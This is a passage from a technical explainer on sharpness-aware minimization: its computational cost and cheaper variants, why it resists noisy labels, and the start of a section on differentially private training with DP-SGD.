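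## The cost of the second gradient and cheaper versions

SAM's second gradient roughly doubles training time. Researchers have proposed many ways to reduce this time, either by changing the SAM step or by using it for only part of training, but some of these methods lose accuracy as a result.

### What a step costs

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs and loss on a batch, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find the slope of the loss for each weight. SAM does both passes twice. In the tests of *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025), SAM ran at about half the speed of SGD on two large networks. It ran at slightly more than half the speed on ResNet-18, because loading images takes a noticeable share of a small network's training time and SAM loads each batch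 only once.

SAM also needs extra memory. It has to return to the original weights after the ascent step, so it keeps a copy of either the weights or the perturbation. For a network with a billion weights stored as 32-bit numbers, the copy takes 4 gigabytes.

SAM can take even longer if it fails with mixed precision, which many training runs use to speed up the arithmetic by doing much of it with 16-bit numbers. When *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) used mixed precision with SAM, the loss stopped being a valid number after about 30 epochs. Without mixed precision, SAM took about four times as long as SGD for the same number of steps. This happened in one set-up, and other hardware or number formats may avoid the problem.

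Searching for ρ adds more computation. Trying the six values that Foret and colleagues tried takes as much computation as twelve SGD runs, if every trial runs to the end. The search grows when other settings vary too. In *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for SGD on CIFAR, three values of each. Three values of ρ raised this to 27 for SAM, each needing twice the computation, so tuning SAM took six times as much computation as tuning SGD. Their method, EISAM, takes a small plain step before each SAM step and was less sensitive to ρ in their tests. However, the size of the plain step is another setting to tune, and the search for EISAM covered 54 combinations.

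### Why the gradients run in sequence

SAM takes its second gradient at w + ρg/‖g‖, so it can't start until it has the first gradient, g. A second processor therefore can't compute the two at the same time. It could take half of the batch instead, but Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, show that this gains little when the batch is small. They measured how long one SGD step took on a graphics processor (GPU):

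| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds per step | 21.7 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 32.9 | 50.0 | 120.2 |

Splitting the batch between two GPUs took longer than running standard SAM on one, at 21.17 seconds per epoch compared with 18.81. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, so a small batch leaves much of it idle, and cutting the batch from 128 to 64 saves only 4% of the time. Exchanging results between the GPUs takes longer than the time this saves.

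Small perturbation groups waste GPU capacity for the same reason. They tend to improve accuracy, as the previous section described, but each group needs its own perturbed weights, so a single GPU must process the groups one after another. Going by the table, two groups of 64 would take 43.4 milliseconds per gradient, compared with 22.7 for one group of 128. Small groups add no time only when several processors already share the batch, as in Foret and colleagues' experiments with eight GPUs, because each processor can keep its own perturbation.

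Using fewer examples for the ascent gradient has the same limit. *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2023) computed this gradient from a quarter of each batch when training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The measured time fell by only 8%, from 13.60 to 12.56 seconds, and accuracy fell from 96.83% to 96.55%.

Xie and colleagues timed several cheaper versions of SAM on one task, training a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10:

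| Method | How it saves time | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | | 18.81 | 94.26% |
| LookSAM | Computes SAM's gradient on every fifth step | 16.28 | 91.42% |
| ESAM | Perturbs a random half of the weights | 15.97 | 94.21% |
| MESA | Replaces the ascent step with a penalty based on past weights | 15.43 | 94.23% |
| AE-SAM | Uses SAM only when the gradient is long | 13.47 | 94.46% |
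| SAMPa | Runs the two gradients on two GPUs | 10.94 | 94.62% |
| SAF | Replaces the ascent step with a penalty based on past outputs | 10.09 | 93.89% |

The table is a better guide to speed than to accuracy. SGD reached 94.20% on this task when trained for twice as many epochs, so SAM had almost no accuracy advantage for the faster methods to preserve.

### Perturbing only some of the weights

Mi and colleagues' method, Sparse SAM, multiplies the perturbation by a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight:

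v = ρ(g/‖g‖) ⊙ m

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The ascent step is then shorter and no longer points in the direction of steepest ascent. One version perturbs the weights whose gradients have the largest average square over a sample of training examples. The other regularly drops the weights with the smallest gradients from the perturbed set and adds random ones in their place.

Leaving half of the weights unperturbed did little harm to Sparse SAM's accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, its two versions scored 81.24% and 80.59%, compared with 81.03% for SAM and 77.80% for SGD. Even with 99% of the weights unperturbed, they scored 80.07% and 79.61%. But SAM and Sparse SAM used twice as much weight decay as SGD, so some of the remaining gain over SGD may come from that rather than from the perturbation. On ImageNet, where all the methods used the same weight decay, SGD scored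 76.67% and SAM 77.25%. Sparse SAM matched SAM with half of the weights unperturbed, but its two versions fell to 76.74% and 77.00% with 90% unperturbed.

An ordinary mask doesn't save time, because the backward pass still computes every entry of g before the mask discards some, and choosing the mask adds work. On CIFAR-10, the time rose from 13.60 seconds for SAM to 15.55 and 14.67 for the two masked versions. A mask saves time only if it lets the hardware skip multiplications, which recent GPUs can do when two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. Mi and colleagues applied such a mask to the gradients that pass from layer to layer in the first backward pass, and the time per step for a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) fell from 4.10 to 3.53 seconds, or 14%. With the same kind of mask, ResNet-18 scored 96.62% on CIFAR-10 and 81.04% on CIFAR-100, losing 0.21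 points on the first and nothing on the second. The saving is limited because the first forward pass and the second gradient still have to be computed in full.

### Using SAM on only some steps

If SAM runs on a fraction f of the steps and SGD on the rest, the average step takes 1 + f gradients. LookSAM, from *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), computes SAM's gradient g′ only at intervals and reuses part of it in between. As *An Adaptive Policy to Employ Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) writes out this kind of reuse, the part to keep is the component of g′ at right angles to the plain gradient:

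g′⊥ = g′ − (gᵀg′/‖g‖²)g

The steps in between compute a new plain gradient g and use

g + α(‖g‖/‖g′⊥‖)g′⊥

where α sets the strength of the stored component. The correction therefore comes from earlier weights and a different batch, whereas SAM takes both gradients from the current batch.

When LookSAM uses SAM on every fifth step, it computes an average of 1.2 gradients per step, 60% of SAM's two. It still took 87% of SAM's time in Xie and colleagues' test, partly because of extra calculations such as the projection above. Its accuracy was 91.42%, well below SGD's. Xie and colleagues used the default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

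AE-SAM, the method of *An Adaptive Policy to Employ Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, uses SAM only when the squared length of the gradient passes a threshold based on its running mean and standard deviation, and otherwise takes a plain step. *EMASAM* (Ratchatorn and Tanaka, 2026) compared this rule with SS-SAM, which in its tests chose between SAM and SGD at random with equal odds. Averaged over four networks on CIFAR-100, SS-SAM and full SAM both scored 80.6%, while AE-SAM scored 80.0% and SGD 78.1%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, AE-SAM scored highest at 72.06%, followed by full SAM at 71.19%, while SS-SAM's 69.58% was barely above the ordinary optimiser's 69.16%. Carefully choosing which steps use SAM may therefore matter more for some networks than for others.

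A simpler choice is to use SAM only at the end of training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports that training with SGD and switching to SAM for only the last few epochs gives nearly the same test accuracy as using SAM throughout, and finds minima that are about as flat. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that a late switch to SAM gives much of the benefit. Using SAM for the last 10% of epochs takes an average of 1.1 gradients per step, 45% fewer than full SAM. Any effect SAM has early in training is lost, but this apparently matters little. The method doesn't change the SAM step or need extra hardware, although someone has to choose when to switch.

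### Running the two gradients in parallel

SAMPa avoids the wait by guessing where the next step will land. Alongside the weights w, it keeps a second point u. At step t, it already has the gradient gₜ, which it computed at uₜ on the current batch. It uses gₜ for both the ascent step and the next guess:

uₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ

One GPU then computes SAM's second gradient, g′ₜ, at wₜ + ρgₜ/‖gₜ‖ on the current batch, while the other computes gₜ₊₁ at uₜ₊₁ on the next batch for the next ascent step. The weights then move to wₜ − ηg′ₜ.

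SAMPa uses an estimate of the uphill direction at the current weights instead of the exact one, and the estimate is usually close. In the earlier two-weight example, the plain step from (2, 0.6) led to (1.988, 0.560) and the SAM step to (1.971, 0.517). The gradient at the first point is about six times as long as at the second, but their directions differ by only one degree, and SAM uses only the direction. The estimate would fail if the two points lay on opposite sides of the valley, where the gradients point in opposite directions, but this seems to be rare in practice. When Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients stayed above 0.99, so the angle between them was at most about 8 degrees.

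The choice of batch matters more. Xie and colleagues also tried using the previous step's g′ as the ascent direction, which needs only one new gradient per step, but this did worse than SGD on all three networks they tested. (Private training still reuses past gradients because this saves privacy budget.) Standard SAM did about as badly when its two gradients came from different batches. For a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the reused gradient gave 95.41% and the mismatched batches 95.50%, against 95.71% for SGD and 95.98% for SAM. The change of batch could therefore explain most of the failure, although the reused gradient also fails to converge on a simple bowl-shaped loss with no batches. SAMPa computes both gradients on the same batch. Xie and colleagues prove that it converges for convex losses with a fixed ρ if the learning rate falls suitably.

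Averaged over five networks, SAMPa scored 95.86% on CIFAR-10 and 78.91% on CIFAR-100, nearly the same as SAM's 95.81% and 78.90%. The version in the timing table, which mixes 20% of gₜ₊₁ into the update, did slightly better, with 95.99% and 79.22%. The improvement probably comes from the mixing, because adding a plain gradient to standard SAM helped almost as much on ResNet-56.

SAMPa was 1.7 times as fast as SAM, but it used two GPUs. Total processor time per epoch rose from 18.8 to 21.9 seconds, and total memory rose from 2,290 to 4,032 mebibytes. SAMPa's advantage also depends on the batch being too small to split efficiently. At 4,096 examples, halving the batch cuts the time of an SGD step by more than half, so two GPUs could speed up standard SAM just as well by sharing the batch.

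### Taking the direction from averaged weights

Ratchatorn and Tanaka's EMASAM needs only one gradient per step. It keeps a running average e of the weights:

eₜ₊₁ = 0.99eₜ + 0.01wₜ₊₁

It then computes a gradient at a distance ρ from the average, in the direction of the current weights:

e + ρ(w − e)/‖w − e‖

The update applies this gradient to w, and the finished network uses e.

Ratchatorn and Tanaka describe the direction w − e as a softer substitute for the worst case because it leads from a stable point towards a less stable one, but it does not generally lead uphill. It is a weighted sum of past updates, so it points against a running average of past gradients. It leads further downhill where the weights have been moving steadily, and uphill mainly where they have been bouncing from side to side. EMASAM therefore neither follows the steepest direction nor uses the current batch to choose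 a direction.

Its accuracy was nevertheless higher than SAM's in most tests. The CIFAR figures here are averages over four networks:

| Task | SGD or AdamW | SAM | Averaged weights alone | EMASAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 80.6% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.45% | 76.71% | 76.51% | 76.87% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 69.16% | 71.19% | 71.04% | 72.00% |

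(AdamW is the usual optimiser for transformers.) Most of the gain on CIFAR comes from averaging the weights, which takes almost no extra computation and could also be done with SAM. Ratchatorn and Tanaka also chose EMASAM's radius from nine values but left SAM's at the default of 0.05. The direction matters on CIFAR-100, where a random one cut the average to 75.2%, but on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, a random direction did as well as EMASAM's. Ratchatorn and Tanaka report the number of backward passes but no running times.

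### Comparing at equal cost

A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of gradients or the same running time. Like Foret and colleagues, Xie and colleagues let SGD run for twice as long, with 400 epochs for SGD and 200 for SAM:

| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 96.14% | 96.49% | 81.08% | 82.53% |
| ResNet-56 | 94.20% | 94.26% | 74.09% | 75.14% |
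| VGG-19 | 94.76% | 95.05% | 74.85% | 74.94% |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 95.71% | 95.98% | 78.00% | 78.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.77% | 97.25% | 81.56% | 83.37% |

SAM did better in all ten comparisons, by 0.06 to 1.81 points. The smallest gains are well within the variation between runs. For the largest network, the extra epochs seem to have helped SGD very little. SAM's lead of 1.81 points on CIFAR-100 is close to the 1.92 that Fu and colleagues found for the same network when both methods trained for the same number of epochs, although they used a different training set-up.

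Training runs that compute the same number of gradients can take different amounts of time. In *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima*, SAM took about twice as long as SGD even with half as many epochs, because it could not use mixed precision. Halving SAM's epochs from 200 to 100 cut the training time of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 from 382 to 196 minutes, but lowered its accuracy from 83.04% to 82.49%.

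Methods with similar running times can also use different amounts of hardware. With 400 epochs, SAMPa's mixed version averaged 79.78% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.92% for SGD. If communication took no time, the two runs would last about equally long, but SAMPa would use two GPUs. Comparing methods by the number of gradients they compute avoids this problem. It would favour late-phase SAM, because if SAM runs for only the last tenth of training, an equal budget gives SGD 10% more epochs.

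## Training on wrong labels

SAM's largest reported gains come from training data with wrong labels. On correctly labelled images it usually raises accuracy by a few percentage points at most, but Foret and colleagues reported a gain of more than 50 points when most of the labels were wrong. Later experiments confirm that SAM helps with label noise, but the size of the gain varies between them, and researchers disagree about why it helps.

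### The standard test

The usual test replaces a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, trains a network on the result, and measures its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. A network can still learn from very noisy labels. If 80% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the cat pictures are still labelled "cat", while each of the nine other labels appears on about 9% of them. A network will therefore do well on the test if it learns the most common label for each kind of picture, and badly if it memorises every training label.

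Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and got these test accuracies:

| Noise | SGD | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. MentorMix, a more complex method designed for noisy labels, was the only specialised method in the comparison that beat SAM, which was not designed for this problem. MentorMix's figures come from earlier work. Training a new network on the labels that the SAM network predicted raised SAM's accuracy at 80% noise to 79.9%.

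The result at 80% noise depends on keeping ρ within a narrow range. Foret and colleagues used 0.1 at the other noise levels but 0.05 here, because it made training more stable. With retraining, as an earlier section described, 0.1 gave a much higher error than 0.05. At 0.02 the error was 73.1%, almost the same as the 73.5% with no perturbation.

They chose ρ using correctly labelled images, which someone with a noisy data set may not have. For random flips this matters less than it seems. If a network has accuracy a on the true labels, its expected accuracy on labels with 80% noise is

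0.2a + (0.8/9)(1 − a) ≈ 0.089 + 0.111a

This rises with a, so ranking the radii on a large enough set of noisy labels would give the same order. The formula fails when the mistakes depend on the picture, as human mistakes do.

### How far later runs agree

Two later papers, on Friendly SAM and SAMPa, include the same kind of test:

| | Foret and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
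|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 |
| ρ up to 60% noise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ρ at 80% noise | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Epoch used for the test | Not stated | Not stated | Best on validation data |
| 20% noise, SGD and SAM | 84.8%, 95.1% | 87.1%, 95.3% | 88.7%, 92.2% |
| 60% noise, SGD and SAM | 48.2%, 90.5% | 52.2%, 90.1% | 76.3%, 83.8% |
| 80% noise, SGD and SAM | 26.2%, 77.9% | 27.9%, 31.7% | 44.4%, 48.0% |

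Li and colleagues come close to the original figures for both methods at noise levels up to 60%. Xie and colleagues also find that SAM does better than SGD, but its advantage at 60% noise is 7.5 points instead of 42.3, mostly because SGD did far better in their runs.

The choice of epoch probably explains much of this. A network trained on wrong labels often reaches its best test accuracy partway through training, then gets worse as it memorises the mistakes. Choosing the best epoch on validation data avoids most of that decline. The low SGD figures in the other two papers look like accuracies from the end of training. Xie and colleagues also gave SGD twice as many epochs as SAM and used slightly softened labels for both, which may have limited memorisation.

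*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen and Tran, 2026) reports the best test accuracy from each run. On CIFAR-100 with 25% or 50% noise, SAM beat SGD by 1.8 to 2.8 points across four networks, compared with 1.1 points for a ResNet-18 trained on correct labels. So when both methods stop at their best epoch, SAM's advantage may be only slightly larger with noisy labels than with correct ones. In *SASSHA* (2025), a ResNet-32 gained 3.1 points from SAM on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise and 6.4 points on CIFAR-100. Mi and colleagues found gains of 3.8 points on CIFAR-100 with 5% noise and 4.9 points with 20%, although their SAM runs also used more weight decay.

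Neither later paper reproduces the 77.9% at 80% noise, but neither copies the original set-up. Li and colleagues kept the radius ρ at 0.1, which Foret and colleagues had already found too large at this noise level. Li and colleagues' own variant, which perturbs the weights only in the batch-specific direction, reached 59.4% with the same radius. It beat SAM by only 0.15 points at 20% noise and 1.6 points at 70%. Xie and colleagues chose a radius of 0.01 after a search that included the original 0.05, which apparently did not help in their runs.

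The noise and the network may also differ between the two studies. Xie and colleagues always replaced a label with a different one, so at 80% noise only 20% of the labels were right. Foret and colleagues say only that they flipped labels at random. If they drew the new label from all ten classes, 28% would still have been right. Their ResNet-32 also seems stronger than Xie and colleagues' network, since it reached 95.1% with a fifth of the labels wrong, while the other reached 94.4% with none wrong. The 77.9% therefore comes from one set-up and one well-chosen radius, and is a poor guide to what SAM will do elsewhere.

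### Why the final minimum cannot explain the peak

In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) tried to explain the peak in test accuracy partway through training. They used 1-SAM, which computes a separate perturbation for each example. On CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, a ResNet-18 reached a best test accuracy of 69.5% with 1-SAM and 52.5% with SGD. Both peaks came long before the training loss converged, so the sharpness of the final minimum can't explain how high they were.

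SAM also reached a higher peak accuracy than gradient descent on a linear model that had more examples than weights and could not fit them all. The loss of such a model has a single minimum, so SAM's advantage there cannot come from choosing a flatter one.

This argument rules out sharpness at convergence, but curvature earlier in training could still matter. It also explains little about accuracy at the end of training, where the gaps between SAM and SGD seem to be largest. Some data sets have no such peak in test accuracy. On a small set of flower photographs with 20% label noise, test accuracy did not fall even after the networks began to overfit.

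Baek and colleagues explain the peak by the order in which a network learns. Correctly labelled examples are in the majority and are consistent with one another, so they dominate the gradient at first. As the network fits them, their gradients shrink and the wrongly labelled examples dominate instead. The height of the peak depends on how much the network has learned from the correct labels before then.

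### Splitting the gradient

To find out how SAM changes this order, Baek and colleagues split each example's gradient into two factors. Suppose there are two classes, the label t is 1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f is its prediction. With the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−tf)), the downhill direction for one example is

−∇loss = t × σ(−tf) × ∇f, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a))

The factor σ(−tf), called the logit scale, is the probability that the network gives to the class opposite to the label. It is near 0 for an example that the network fits well and near 1 for one that it gets badly wrong. The factor ∇f, the Jacobian, is the effect of each weight on the output. Moving the weights uphill can change both factors.

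In a linear model, f = wᵀx and the Jacobian is just x, which does not depend on the weights. Any effect of SAM must therefore come from the logit scale. Write z = tf for the margin, which is positive when the prediction agrees with the label. The ascent step for this example moves w by −ρtx/‖x‖, which lowers the margin by C = ρ‖x‖. SAM therefore multiplies the example's gradient by

σ(−z + C)/σ(−z) = (1 + exp(z))/(1 + exp(z − C))

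This factor is close to 1 when z is very negative and rises towards exp(C) as z grows. SAM therefore enlarges every gradient, especially those of well-fitted examples.

Suppose there are ten examples with C = 1, seven with correct labels and three with wrong ones. The model has learned the true classes, so z = 3 for the seven and z = −3 for the three.

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
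| Logit scale with SGD | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Logit scale with 1-SAM | 0.119 | 0.982 |
| Increase | 2.51 times | 1.03 times |
| Sum over the group, SGD | 0.33 | 2.86 |
| Sum over the group, 1-SAM | 0.83 | 2.95 |

The correct labels supply 10% of the total with SGD and 22% with 1-SAM. The wrong labels supply most of the total with both methods, but the correct ones keep more influence for longer with 1-SAM.

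Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 40% label noise and 1,000 dimensions, only one of them informative about the class. The best test accuracy rose steadily as they increased ρ from 0 to 0.18. In the limit of a very large ρ, every example gets a logit scale of 1 and the update becomes the average of tx. The correctly labelled examples then outweigh the mislabelled ones because they are in the majority.

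n-SAM, which uses a single perturbation for the whole data set, lowers the margins by different amounts. It can lower those of the highest-loss examples most, which removes the preference for well-fitted ones. In the same experiment, n-SAM made little difference until ρ was very large, and the plotted run used 100,000. With a large ρ, it also ended with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy, so the flatter solution was not the more accurate one even in this simple model.

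### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network the Jacobian depends on the weights too. Baek and colleagues therefore built two hybrids. One uses the perturbed weights only for the logit scale, and the other uses them only for the Jacobian. These are the best test accuracies of the ResNet-18 with 30% noise:

| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| Perturbed logit scale only | 54.13% |
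| Perturbed Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| 1-SAM | 69.47% |

The Jacobian alone keeps 98% of the gain, and the logit scale alone keeps 10%. SAM increases the logit scale more for correctly labelled examples in this network, as the linear theory predicts, but the increase contributes little to accuracy. The pattern was the same in two-layer networks with and without rectifiers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier attributed SAM's robustness in neural networks to the logit scale, and this experiment is strong evidence against that.

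The two-layer linear network shows what the Jacobian part does. Its output is f = vᵀWx, where W holds the first layer's weights, v holds the second layer's, and h = Wx is the list of hidden activations. The gradient of f is h with respect to v and vxᵀ with respect to W. Let J be the length of the whole gradient. The ascent step changes v to v − tρh/J and W to W − tρvxᵀ/J. Putting the new weights into the Jacobian gives these downhill directions:

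for W: σ(−tf) × (tv − (ρ/J)h)xᵀ

for v: σ(−tf) × (th − (ρ‖x‖²/J)v)

With ρ = 0 these are the usual SGD directions. The added terms do not contain the label t, so they shrink the activations h and the last-layer weights v whether the label is right or wrong, much as a penalty on their size would. Baek and colleagues found that both also shrank when they trained the ResNet-18 with SAM.

Smaller activations and weights keep the network's scores close together, which limits how far the losses of different examples can diverge. If no class's score can exceed another's by more than c, the cross-entropy loss with K classes lies between

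log(1 + (K − 1)exp(−c)) and log(1 + (K − 1)exp(c))

With ten classes and c = 10, a well-fitted example can have a loss of 0.0004, so it has almost no further influence on training. With c = 3, its loss cannot fall below 0.37, so correctly labelled examples continue to influence training after the network has learned to classify them. This resembles the up-weighting in the linear model, but here it comes from the size of the scores instead of a direct change to the logit scale.

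To see how much this accounts for, Baek and colleagues trained with SGD and added penalties on the last hidden layer's activations and the last layer's weights. The penalties raised the best accuracy to 60.8%, an improvement about half as large as 1-SAM's. The other half must come from effects that the penalties miss, perhaps in earlier layers. Without label noise, the penalties gained only about 1 point, while 1-SAM gained 8, so they explain very little of SAM's benefit with clean labels.

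The set-up probably exaggerates the size of these effects. Baek and colleagues used no data augmentation, and they replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation because 1-SAM was unstable without the change. Their SGD baseline of 52.5% at 30% noise is far below the 84.2% that Xie and colleagues got at 40%. 1-SAM is too slow for most practical training. The ablation is good evidence about which part of the gradient matters in this network, but it is not a reason to expect a 17-point gain from ordinary SAM.

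### The down-weighting account

In late 2024, Luong and colleagues pointed out that SAM enlarges the gradients of wrongly labelled examples as well as correctly labelled ones. Giving more weight to correct labels therefore only partly explains why the network memorises wrong ones more slowly. The researchers looked instead at individual entries of the batch gradient, each of which corresponds to one network parameter.

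Their theory also uses a linear model. Take two examples of the same true class, one with the correct label and one with the wrong label, that share the value of some feature. Their gradients for that feature's weight have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. Once the model has learned the true class, the wrong label has the larger gradient and decides the direction of the update. With the margins from the earlier example, the remainder is proportional to

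SGD: 0.953 − 0.047 = 0.905

1-SAM: 0.982 − 0.119 = 0.863

When a correctly labelled example and a wrongly labelled one share a feature, their gradients for that feature partly cancel. SAM enlarges both gradients but makes the remainder 5% smaller. Luong and colleagues prove that the remainder shrinks but keeps its sign whenever the model predicts the true class for both examples with similar confidence and the inputs have the same length. This result covers only shared features. If a feature appears only in the wrongly labelled example, nothing cancels its gradient, and SAM makes that gradient 3% larger. A network can use such features to memorise a single picture.

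Luong and colleagues then studied deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. Between 35% and 45% of the entries in SAM's gradient had the same sign as in SGD's but were smaller. They compared SGD's values for these entries with the gradient of the wrongly labelled examples alone, and the cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 during training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because wrongly labelled examples dominate the whole gradient late in training, so the other entries might match their gradient just as well.

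In a more convincing ablation, they restored the reduced entries to their SGD values and left the rest of SAM's gradient alone. By the end of training, the network had fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under normal SAM, while its accuracy on the correctly labelled training examples was about the same. Reducing these entries is therefore essential to SAM's resistance to memorisation in these networks.

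Luong and colleagues also proposed SANER, which reduces the same entries further by multiplying them by 1 − α, with α rising to 0.5 over the first 50 epochs. It needs no extra gradients. A positive α slowed the fitting of wrong labels, and a negative one sped it up. At 50% random noise, SANER raised the best accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 88.8% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100. With correct labels, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of SAM's. SANER also helped in very wide networks, where SAM by itself fitted the wrong labels as fast as SGD did.

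### Where the two accounts conflict

In the linear model, the two explanations describe the same effect. SAM increases the small gradients of correctly labelled examples by more than the large gradients of wrongly labelled ones. Baek and colleagues describe this as a larger share for the correct labels, while Luong and colleagues describe it as a smaller share for the wrong ones. Luong and colleagues call their explanation complementary.

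The conflict concerns deep networks. The down-weighting proof relies entirely on the logit scale, because a linear model's Jacobian never changes. But in the ResNet-18 that Baek and colleagues trained, perturbing the logit scale alone produced little of the gain. The proof therefore probably doesn't describe the main cause in deep networks, although down-weighting does occur. Luong and colleagues compared complete gradients in deep networks, so the smaller entries they found could come from the Jacobian. A penalty that shrinks activations and last-layer weights would also make some gradient entries smaller.

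Differences between the experiments make it hard to tell whether the two accounts describe one mechanism. Baek and colleagues perturbed each example separately and looked at peak test accuracy. Luong and colleagues used one perturbation per batch in their deep networks, and their ablation measured how many wrong labels the network had fitted by the end of training. Most of that fitting happened after epoch 100, when they also cut the learning rate to a tenth. Measuring the reduced entries in each of the two hybrids would test whether the mechanism is the same. If the Jacobian hybrid reduced the same entries as full SAM, the down-weighting would be a consequence of the effect Baek and colleagues found.

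### Realistic mistakes

Random flips are a convenient test but an unrealistic one. People confuse cats with dogs more often than cats with lorries, and they make more mistakes on unclear pictures. Luong and colleagues tested three more realistic kinds of noise on a ResNet-18. One swaps labels between particular classes, such as cat to dog on CIFAR-10. Another makes the chance of a mistake depend on the picture. The third uses labels that human annotators actually got wrong. These are the best test accuracies:

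| Noise | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, SANER | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 61.2% | 66.3% |
| Particular classes, 25% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| Particular classes, 50% | 81.9% | 82.3% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Picture-dependent, 50% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| Human labels | 86.3% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 64.8% |

Scores are low for swaps between particular classes at 50% noise because the labels lack information that SAM cannot recover. If half of the cats are labelled "dog", a network has no basis in the labels for choosing "cat" over "dog" when it sees a cat. On CIFAR-10 this affects four of the ten classes, so a network that guessed between the two labels for those classes and got everything else right would score about 80%.

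The table has no SGD column, so it doesn't show how far SAM improves on ordinary training. Luong and colleagues make that comparison on Mini-WebVision, a set of web images in 50 classes with naturally occurring label errors. Tested on clean ImageNet images, a ResNet-18 scored 65.0% with SGD, 67.5% with SAM and 70.8% with SANER. SAM's gain of 2.5 points is similar to its gains under random noise when each method is scored at its best epoch.

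Combining SAM with methods designed for noisy labels can also improve accuracy, but not reliably. Co-teaching, for example, trains two networks that choose examples for each other. In the same paper, adding co-teaching to SAM raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.7% to 72.5% at 25% random noise, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 88.8% to 86.9% at 50%. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) adapts SAM itself to noisy labels.

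## Differentially private training

A trained network can leak information about individual records in its training data. Differential privacy (DP) limits this leakage by adding random noise during training, which also makes the network less accurate. The noise shifts the weights at every step, so private training should benefit from a flat region of the loss. But SAM computes two gradients from the same data at each step, and under DP each one uses up part of a fixed privacy budget.

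### The guarantee

Let M be a random procedure, such as a training run, and let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. The factor e^ε is 2.7 when ε is 1 and 20 when ε is 3. At ε = 3, including a person's record can raise the chance of an outcome from 1% to about 20% at most, plus a small extra probability allowed by δ. Mironov (2017) notes in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that δ should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, because a procedure could otherwise completely expose a fraction δ of them. The CIFAR-10 experiments in this section use δ = 10⁻⁵, which is fairly loose because 1/n is 2 ×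 10⁻⁵ for 50,000 training images.

Private training relies on two properties of differential privacy, composition and post-processing. Composition means that if one release is (ε₁, δ₁)-private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-private, the two together are at worst (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private, even if the second depends on the result of the first. The post-processing property means that a calculation using only private results, without going back to the data, does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

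### DP-SGD

The standard private method, DP-SGD, adds noise to each gradient before using it. It draws a batch by including every training example independently with probability q. It then shortens, or clips, any example's gradient gᵢ that is longer than a threshold C, adds up the results and adds Gaussian noise:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

g̃ = (1/b)(Σ ḡᵢ + σCz)

w ← w − ηg̃

Here b is the expected batch size, z is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, one per weight, and σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. The noise on each weight has standard deviation σC, which is enough to hide a change of that size. The new weights are post-processing of g̃, so for a given δ, the ε of the whole run depends only on σ, q and the number of steps. Random batches improve privacy because any given record is usually absent from a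 batch. *Lap2* (2026) notes that the privacy loss of a step falls with the square of the sampling rate.

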